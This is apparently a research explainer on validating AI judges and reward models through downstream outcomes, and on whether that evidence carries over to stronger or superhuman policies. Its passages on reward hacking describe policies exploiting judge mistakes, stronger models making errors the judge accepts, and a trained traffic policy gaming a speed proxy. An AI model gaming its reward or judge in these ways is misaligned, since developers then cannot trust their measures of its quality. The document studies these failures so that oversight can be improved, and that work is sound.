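# Whether downstream validation of AI judges can extend to superhuman policies

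## What does it mean to validate an AI judge by its results?

An AI judge is a model that scores, accepts or rejects the outputs of another model, called the policy. Most AI judges are large language models that receive an output along with instructions for grading it. Others are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to return a single number for any output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for language models as judges: measuring how well a system performs, improving a model during training, and building datasets. Training is the riskiest of these because a mistaken score changes the policy itself.

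Developers need judges for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code against tests. No such program exists for a short story or a long task done by an AI agent, where several outcomes may be acceptable. Reward models and language-model judges give feedback on these tasks, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that their scores remain proxies for what the developer wants.

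Somebody therefore has to check the judge. One way is downstream validation, which means acting on the judge's scores and seeing whether things turn out better. The criterion is the result or measurement that the scores should predict, such as marks from independent experts or the behaviour of customers.

### From a score to a reward or a choice

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of items that a response should satisfy, and each item carries a weight. The judge reads the question, the response and one item, and returns True or False. The reward is then:

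reward = (sum of the weights of all items marked True) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

A response that earns 7 of 10 possible points gets a reward of 0.7. An item with a negative weight describes a fault, so a True verdict on it lowers the reward.

A training algorithm turns these rewards into changes in the policy. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question, eight in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. It gives each response an advantage:

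advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The policy moves toward whatever the judge scores above the group's average, whether or not the judge is right. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the policy.

In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n responses, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training favours responses that the judge scores highly. It increases with a larger n or a longer training run.

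### Why labels are often missing

The more familiar way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with labels that people have given to the same outputs. Often there are too many outputs for people to label. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that wrote hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week, each explaining why a member might like a title, while human raters labelled about 300 a week. A person may also need hours to follow a single output if it is a long chain of reasoning or a long series of actions by an agent.

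In other cases no single correct label exists. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on its cultural setting, and careful raters may disagree for good reasons. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge ranked best by the usual method, which forces each item into one label, performed 34% worse than the judge they selected after allowing for this ambiguity.

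Even good labels may not show whether a judge is fit for its job. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, a figure many teams would accept. When used to pick the best of four responses, however, the judge captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all four responses were good or all were poor, but selection depends on telling apart responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the system picks at random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

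Social scientists distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring the right thing). An AI judge can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges in commercial use that gave nearly the same verdicts when run twice, yet strongly favoured answers according to their position in the prompt. Downstream validation tests for one form of validity, called predictive validity, which means that a judge's scores should predict observable things that depend on the quality in question.

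### Three kinds of downstream evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is a gain from best-of-n. A researcher lets the judge choose among n responses and scores the chosen responses by the criterion. Landesberg's measure, recovery, puts the gain on a scale from 0% (no better than a random choice) to 100% (as good as a perfect one). Zhang and colleagues found that the chosen responses scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single response at n = 4 and 17.2 points higher at n = 40. Their criterion was the score from a larger language model, so the result shows that another AI system rated the judge's choices higher, but not that a doctor would have agreed.

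A more demanding test is to train a policy on the judge's scores and then measure the policy's quality by some other means. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, describes this as a popular form of validation. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on AI feedback and then had human evaluators measure how often it won comparisons and how harmless it was. This is closer to how developers use judges, but the outcome depends on more than the judge's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10 generally trained better policies than judges that answered True or False, though they weren't consistently more accurate. The policies were better because the finer scale produced fewer ties, which GRPO ignores.

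Results in the field are the third kind. Netflix ran a five-week A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a product to different groups of users, on tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations approved by the judge shifted their viewing toward titles they had not watched before, and more of their browsing sessions ended in playing something. Because the comparison group saw no explanations, the gain reflects the whole system of writer, judge and revision, and the judge's own share is unknown. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* proposes scoring the outputs from both arms of an A/B test and checking whether the version with the higher score also did better with users, which would isolate the judge better.

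Field results can also expose harms that no rubric covers. Teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of launched experiments to keep a secondary measure, such as session length or crash rate, from getting worse. Evaluation before launch did not flag those problems.

### A judge that passes

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 1,000 questions twice each, and each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 20%. If the judge accepts only one of the two answers, the system keeps that one. If it accepts both or neither, the system picks one at random.

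On average, both answers are correct for 250 questions and both are wrong for another 250, so the judge can make no difference there. In the other 500, one answer is correct and one is wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of each other, it picks the correct answer in 360 of these and the wrong one in 10. A coin toss decides the remaining 130, 65 of them correctly. The total is 250 + 360 + 65 = 675 correct answers, against 500 for a random choice and 750 for a perfect one. Recovery is 175 ÷ 250, or 70%. By any ordinary standard this judge has passed, and the developer only needed a way to count correct answers at the end, without anyone labeling individual verdicts during use.

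### The inference from an old policy to a new one

A developer who has such a result will want to use it for the next model. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

- Record: with policy P, judge J, optimisation pressure k and criterion C, acting on J's scores improved C.
- Claim: with a new policy P′, acting on J's scores will also bring a real improvement.

Four things may differ between the record and the situation that the claim describes: the policy, the judge, the optimisation pressure and the criterion.

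A change of policy alone can invalidate the inference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stronger policy gets 80% of its answers right, but its remaining mistakes are subtle enough that the judge accepts 80% of them. Best-of-2 now yields 816 correct answers in 1,000, where a random choice would give 800 and a perfect one 960. Recovery has dropped from 70% to 10%. For a judge of this simple kind, recovery in best-of-2 equals the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.9 − 0.2 for the old policy and 0.9 − 0.8 for the new one. Recovery fell because the judge accepts more of the new policy's mistakes, and the policy's own accuracy does not enter the calculation. The accuracy of the final answers still rose from 67.5% to 81.6%, so a developer who watched only that number could easily credit the judge with the improvement.

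The judge may also change, sometimes without anyone treating it as a change. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, argues that validation applies to a specific combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. On this view, a team that edits the prompt or moves to a newer model has a new judge that has not yet been validated.

Optimisation pressure usually grows, but Landesberg limits his conclusions to a single round of selection with a fixed policy and excludes repeated optimisation. Extending a best-of-4 result to a long training run goes well past that limit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since policies in that study earned rising scores from an ordinary judge in training and then falling scores from a better one.

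Validation against one criterion, such as known answers to exam questions, may end up being used to support a claim about research advice, for which nobody has the answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the reference and inputs it is based on.

In practice several of these tend to change at once, because a new policy often comes with a longer training run, harder tasks and an updated judge. In measurement theory, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context. Yet according to Chehbouni and colleagues in *LLJ Cards*, users of AI judges frequently assume that earlier studies have validated a judge and apply it to new tasks without checking again. Some reliance on earlier validation is unavoidable, since all evidence about a judge comes from existing outputs.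 How much is reasonable depends on which of the four things changed, and by how much.

### What "superhuman" means

A superhuman policy here means one that is better at a given task than the people available to evaluate its outputs. Whether a policy is superhuman therefore depends on both the task and the evaluators. A policy that writes contracts may be superhuman when the reviewers are crowd workers, but not when they are specialist lawyers with a week to do the review. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the policy and its judge or evaluator. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need help from a model to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

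An output can be checkable even if no person could have produced it. For example, a computer can verify every step of a formal proof that no available mathematician could have written. Validation becomes difficult when the policy is superhuman and no such check exists.

Models' abilities vary widely across tasks, so the word "superhuman" does not fit a model as a whole. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When only consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question counted, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers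 built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures describe weak spots and not everyday error rates. Yet recent language models have also reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

One report from an AI agent might therefore contain both an argument that none of its reviewers can follow and a misread chart that any of them would catch. Judges are also uneven, since most of them are language models too. A judge that spots an error in one version of an answer may miss the same error in another, and a single successful test will not reveal this.

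### Three threats to the inference

The most basic threat is the lack of a competent evaluator. If nobody can tell whether the new policy's outputs are good, the developer has no criterion for repeating the test. Researchers hope to fill this gap with scalable oversight, a set of methods that let weaker evaluators supervise stronger models, usually with AI help. One such method is debate, in which one model proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides between them.

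Another difficulty is that some outcomes are lagged, meaning they become observable only some time after the policy produces its output. Real consequences might eventually show whether a piece of advice was good, but by then training may be over and the model already in use. In the meantime, developers can train on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the later one, but they then have to show that the surrogate still predicts the outcome for the new policy.

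Reward hacking undermines a judge's track record even when evaluators are competent and results come quickly. Training rewards whatever raises the judge's score, including outputs that exploit its mistakes, so a policy may gain approval without a matching gain in true quality. Detecting this takes a hidden check, which is a test of true correctness that is not available to the judge or used in training. Hidden checks are hardest to build for tasks where the policy is more capable than its evaluators.

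## How well do downstream tests work on today's models?

Before applying a judge's test results to a stronger policy, a developer needs to know what a good result means for the policy already tested. The most useful evidence comes from researchers who used several judges for training or selection under the same conditions and compared the outcomes. Most of them were looking for a faster, cheaper measurement that would predict those outcomes.

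The usual quick way to evaluate a judge is to measure its accuracy. A researcher gives the judge two or more responses to the same prompt, one of which is known to be the best, and counts how often the judge scores that one highest. Downstream tests are needed because accuracy doesn't perfectly predict downstream results.

### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the full test on nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model using a reward model's scores. They used each reward model to train a separate copy of the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. The original policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses, and its top choice for each prompt was paired with another of the 16. Direct preference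 optimisation (DPO) then made the chosen response in each pair more likely and the other response less likely. All the responses were written before training began, so no reward model scored responses from a policy it had helped train.

The nine trained policies were then tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Over six days, they and a few comparison models collected 12,190 votes. The best trained policy reached 1216 on the site's rating scale, against 1178 for the untrained one. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained policy, though within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular and scored high on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

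A reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that people had already voted on was the best predictor of the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models barely predicted the ratings, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

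The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine judges, so by the standard formula its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the best of many measurements that the researchers compared, so it would probably be lower on a new set of judges. The researchers limit the result to one base model and one training algorithm.

### Selection is easier to predict than training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes by simulating them. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of preference data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Then they treated one reward model as the truth and the other nine as flawed judges, and repeated this with each of the ten in turn, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the flawed judge had delivered:

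share of gain = (true reward after using the flawed judge − true reward at the start) ÷ (true reward after using the true judge − true reward at the start)

They did this for best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, has the policy write new responses throughout training and adjusts it according to their scores. More accurate judges generally delivered more of the gain, and the link was stronger for best-of-n. But judges with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

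One reason is that accuracy counts errors without distinguishing between kinds of error. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. The part of any rise in score that reflects a real improvement is then, on average:

real share = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the judge ranks 75% of pairs correctly and half of every point gained in its score is real improvement. Under these assumptions, a developer would need to know only the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested this prediction on their judges and found clear exceptions. When one reward model served as the ground truth, true reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every flawed judge, including some about as accurate as those in the first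 case, a difference that random noise alone would not produce.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. They also had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses per question in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87.

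The same researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training, and a comparable model trained with DPO had reached 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but beyond a certain point a better benchmark score made little difference. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO model.

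Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different models, even though both descended from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark barely helped the policy. The gap remained when the researchers changed a training setting that might have caused it. They found a similar contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning on other benchmarks.

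In a more recent comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and repeated every run three times. They also tried versions of accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. These usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

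| Study | Judges | How the judge was used | What counted as success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-n | score from another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | score from another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | mostly tasks with checkable answers | 0.87 |
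| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | mostly tasks with checkable answers | levels off; poor if judge and policy are mismatched |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | a policy gradient method similar to PPO | score from another reward model | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The link is stronger in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. The link also depends on the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match best-of-n and PPO results much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

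### Why the two uses differ

Best-of-n limits the damage that a judge can do. It selects from responses written by the unchanged policy, so best-of-16 can make any particular response at most 16 times as likely. If the judge gives top marks to a mistake that appears in one response in 1,000, best-of-16 can raise its frequency to at most 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each time the mistake earns a high score, the policy becomes more likely to repeat it, so the mistake is rewarded more often in the next round. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, which slows this process.

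As training changes the policy, different abilities of the judge matter. Wen and colleagues built separate tests from responses of different quality. For best-of-n, the most informative tests measured whether the judge could tell middling responses from poor ones. For PPO, they measured whether it could tell the best responses from middling ones, probably because PPO changes the policy more and produces more responses near the top. A test built from the policy's early responses may therefore measure distinctions that no longer matter by the end of training.

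In the same study, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n result on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with the PPO result. This may be because PPO trains one policy on all kinds of prompt at once, so what the policy learns from one kind can affect how it does on the others.

Wen and colleagues tested judges on responses from the policy they were going to train. This predicted PPO results slightly better than the original benchmark did, but best-of-n results worse. According to Shang and colleagues, it also matters how likely the policy is to write each kind of response, which a list of correct and incorrect verdicts leaves out. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark scores, one of which kept improving a policy while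 the other made it collapse.

### A good correlation and a poor choice

Best-of-n is the easier case to predict, but only if the test resembles the choice the judge will make. An invented example shows how the judge Landesberg examined could have an overall correlation of 0.47 but a recovery of only 21%. Two responses to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt have 0.2 and 0.1. The judge scores the first pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the second pair 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation across all four responses is 0.96, yet the judge picks the worse response both times. The high correlation comes from the difference between the prompts, which doesn't help the judge choose between two responses to the same prompt.

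Landesberg separated these two abilities by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses. The main data had 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for 19%. Within prompts, the judge's correlation fell to 0.27. The judge, a version of GPT-5, also used only about 20 different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so it gave tied scores in about two thirds of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

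The result also depends on how hard the choices are. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. A developer who validates a judge on a mixture of good and terrible responses will overestimate how well it can choose among several good ones.

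Better judges exist. On a shared set of 500 prompts, five judges captured between 19% and 69% of the possible gain. All five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, and the two with the highest within-prompt correlations were among the three that captured the most gain. This fits the close match that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n, since most of their benchmark involves choosing between responses to one prompt. However, their correlation of 0.87 is across judges, so it helps a developer find the better of two judges but doesn't guarantee that either is good enough.

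One way to reduce ties is to ask the judge to compare responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though some pairs included an obviously poor response. The advantage disappeared in a smaller test in which the judge compared every pair among four responses. GPT-5 captured 69% of the gain with comparisons and 80% with ordinary scores, and a weaker judge also did worse with comparisons. That test used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for the weaker judge, but it still gives developers a reason to test the exact procedure their system will use, including the number of responses.

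### Less accurate verdicts, better policies

Improving a judge's accuracy may not improve its usefulness, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing ratings from 0 to 10 with True or False verdicts, keeping everything else the same. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on questions in medicine and science. The judge was either GPT-OSS-20B or a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. With four test sets, this gave 16 comparisons.

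Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If ratings and True or False verdicts were equally good, ratings would win 10 or more by chance about 23% of the time, so the total is weak evidence by itself. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than True or False verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. With the Qwen judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but won only three of eight comparisons.

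Part of the advantage of ratings probably comes from fewer ties, because even a somewhat inaccurate rating can separate two responses that would both correctly be judged True. The accuracy figures call for some caution, because a rating earns partial credit for being close to the reference and a True or False verdict does not. Many of the differences between policies were also small. On one medical test set, the averages were 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 without, and the second figure varied by 0.014 from run to run.

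Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings, though many developers ask for the explanation first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation may lead it to a mistaken verdict.

### Who grades the outcome

Zhang and colleagues graded the trained policies with GPT-OSS-120B, the same larger language model that scored their best-of-n choices. It was also one of three models that set the reference labels for accuracy.

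An outcome should be able to show that the judge is wrong, but when the final grader is also an AI model, it can do this only where the two models don't share the same mistakes. If both grade a confident but incorrect medical claim as correct, training will make the claim more common and the final scores will rise. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B belong to the same family of models, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Ratings may have done better with GPT-OSS-20B because it is the more capable judge or because its finer preferences resemble those of GPT-OSS-120B, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

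An AI grader is less of a problem in the simulations by Wen and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues. Both groups wanted to learn how a judge's departures from some standard affect training, and a reward model can define the standard for that purpose. But their results don't show that any policy became more helpful to people.

Human votes are closer to a real outcome, but presentation can influence voters. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Chatbot Arena ratings for writing style, a judge's accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings slightly less well, while its accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted them equally well. Landesberg used checkable answers, the firmest criterion, in a separate test on 512 mathematics problems, and the judge captured about 30% of the possible gain.

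### What a passed test certifies

The same judge can raise a policy's scores when used one way and lower them when used another, even on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B select among n complete answers to science questions by Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores improved at every value of n. They also tried beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the policy continues only the most promising ones. The average score fell from 55.1 to 40.5 with the smallest search and to 51.0 with the largest. A judge that can identify good complete answers may be unable to tell which unfinished answers are promising.

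Changing the policy can reverse the result too. On the same questions, beam search with the same judge raised the score of a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 36.5 to as much as 46.3. A developer who had tested only this policy would have had good reason to recommend the method, but it would have failed on the larger policy.

A passed test therefore validates a judge only for the policy, use and criterion tested, though the evidence for that combination can be strong. If a judge's choices among 16 responses produce more correct answers to a fair sample of questions, the judge is useful for choosing among 16 responses from that policy to questions of that kind, even if the developer doesn't know why it works. However, the policies trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the published evidence covers only a small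 part of current practice.

Based on their PPO results, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the method that produced the highest-scoring reward model, rather than use that model off the shelf, and to start from a model related to their own policy.

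## Does evidence from weaker policies carry over to stronger ones?

A developer who replaces a policy with a stronger one usually wants to keep the judge. But the judge's scores may not track quality on the new policy's outputs, even though they did on the old one's. This statistical problem remains even when the old evidence is easiest to assess, which is when someone can quickly find out how good each output is and nobody has trained the new policy against the judge.

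### Old judges and newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Four weaker language models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on an average attempt, and five stronger, mostly newer models solved 42% to 50%. Judges chose between a correct and a wrong answer from the same model, so they could not rely on differences in style between models. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it picked the correct answer when the two were shown in either order, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

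Three base models were each trained as judges in three ways, on pairs from the weaker models. All nine judges were less accurate on pairs from the stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and by 3.6 on average. The judge that did best on the weaker models' pairs fell from 71.4% to 65.2%.

The same base models also did worse on the stronger models' pairs before any training as judges, losing between 2.7 and 4.7 points, or 3.5 on average. This suggests that the judges' drop isn't simply a result of outdated training. Both sets of pairs came from the same problems, so the most likely explanation is that a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to tell from its correct ones.

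Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers still helped in all nine settings, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost about one point on average on the weaker models' pairs, so the benefit came mainly from matching the training data to the new policies. However, the researchers could retrain the judges only because they knew which answers were correct.

The size of the loss depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 fields, the drops were between 0.1 and 1.8 points. New questions can cause a larger loss than new policies. Judges trained on weaker models lost an average of 4.6 points on unfamiliar mathematics problems answered by those same models, compared with problems from their training. Stronger policies usually get harder tasks too, so in practice a judge may have both losses.

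The order of the nine judges hardly changed when the answers came from stronger models. Two pairs of judges with similar scores swapped places, and another two judges tied. By contrast, Norman and colleagues found that judges moved by up to 14 places in a ranking of 21 when the benchmark changed. Evidence from weaker models may therefore be a fair guide to which judge is better for a stronger model on the same kind of task, even when it overstates how accurate that judge will be. But the nine judges differed widely in accuracy, so their order was less likely to change. The stronger models were also only about twice as likely as the weaker ones to solve a problem, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a judge would lose if the difference in ability were larger.

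### A judge can be right and still not teach

A judge may stay accurate on a new policy and still be of little use for training it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses a policy is likely to write for a single prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that gives four responses 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but the differences are so small that they provide almost no training signal.

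They proved that the minimum time needed to improve a policy grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in the judge's scores across the policy's responses. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. In their proof, judge A gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else, and judge B does the same with a different excellent response. A policy that sometimes writes the response A scores highly, but almost never the one B does, learns quickly from A and very slowly from B. The reverse is true for another policy, so neither judge is better in general.

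To test the theory, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. They made one of these perfectly accurate by taking the reward model that served as the truth and squeezing its scores closer together without changing their order. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's responses correctly. After one pass through the training data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The highest correlation, 0.94, was with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the artificial one. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where gains from the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with four public reward models, which one produced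 the best result depended on the policy.

A stronger policy can easily cause this problem. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a weak policy satisfies between five and nine of them. Training can use the differences in score between its responses. If a stronger policy satisfies all ten every time, each response earns a reward of 1.0 and, under GRPO, the group has no effect on training, even though the judge has made no mistake. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would undo a uniform compression like the one in the experiment, but it can't create differences between tied rewards.

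This failure is less dangerous than rewarding bad answers, because the policy only stops improving. It is also easy to detect, since a developer can measure the variance of the judge's scores on the new policy's responses without any labels. It has little effect on best-of-n, because a perfectly accurate judge always picks the best response, however close the scores are.

### What a correlation guarantees

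The evidence about a judge is often a correlation between its scores and true quality on the old policy's outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out in *Correlated Proxies* how much improvement such a correlation guarantees for a different policy.

Let S be the judge's score and Q the true quality, both standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the old policy's outputs. Let r be their correlation over those same outputs. The proof has three steps.

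1. Define D = S − rQ, the part of the score that quality does not explain. Over the old policy's outputs, D has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
2. The new policy produces the same outputs in different proportions, which can raise the average of D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² measures how far the proportions have moved.
3. The new average of D equals the gain in the judge's score minus r times the gain in true quality. That difference can therefore be no larger than √((1 − r²)χ²).

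Rearranging gives the guarantee, with both gains in standard deviations of the old policy's outputs:

true gain ≥ (judge gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) ÷ r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the sum over all outputs of (new probability − old probability)² ÷ old probability. It is 0 if the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave 1% of the time, χ² is 99. The guarantee applies only if every output of the new policy was possible under the old one.

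Best-of-n is a convenient example because its χ² has a simple formula. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of the old policy's responses, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Squaring this ratio, averaging over all values of u and subtracting 1 gives χ² = (n − 1)² ÷ (2n − 1). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the same expression as an upper bound, since ties between scores can make χ² smaller.

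Suppose S and Q are normally distributed with r = 0.8, a much higher correlation than the 0.47 for the judge Landesberg examined. With n = 4, the average score of the chosen response is 1.03 standard deviations above the old average, and χ² is 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.29. The penalty is √(0.36 × 1.29), or about 0.68. The guaranteed gain is therefore (1.03 − 0.68) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.44.

| n | Judge gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain if S and Q are jointly normal |
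|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | none | 1.87 |

The guarantee peaks at about 0.45 when n is 5 or 6 and disappears at n = 22. With a better judge, the guarantee lasts to a larger n, but it still disappears. According to Mroueh's bounds, the judge's own gain grows no faster than roughly the square root of log n if extreme scores are rare. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of n, so it eventually exceeds the gain for any correlation below 1. A guarantee requires a correlation above about 0.91 at n = 64 and about 0.99 at n = 1,000. At the correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg measured between responses to the same prompt, there is no guarantee even at n = 4.

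### Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing

In the normal example, the actual gain keeps growing long after the guarantee ends. Landesberg's judge also captured 21% of the possible gain at best-of-4, where its correlation guaranteed no gain. The guarantee is conservative because it covers every policy that moves a given distance and raises the judge's score by a given amount, including one that happens to favour exactly the outputs the judge overrates.

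Best-of-n selects responses only by their scores, so it can't single out overrated ones in this way. Its true gain depends only on the average quality of responses at each score, which a developer can measure on the old policy if the sample includes enough high-scoring responses. A new model may write different responses that earn the same scores, so the old policy's averages may not apply to it.

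The formula can also fail to guarantee improvement when improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which some policy would raise both the judge's score and true quality, but the formula doesn't give a positive number for any policy.

However, Laidlaw and colleagues found real failures when they trained policies in five simulated settings on a measure that correlated with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. Without a penalty for moving away from that behaviour, the trained policy was worse than the starting policy in all five. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable stand-in for short journeys as long as the cars drove as people do. The trained policy raised average speed by blocking the slip roads, which kept the motorway clear while the cars behind waited indefinitely. In the language-model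 setting, where a larger reward model provided the true reward, that reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty but rose to 16.9 with a penalty based on χ².

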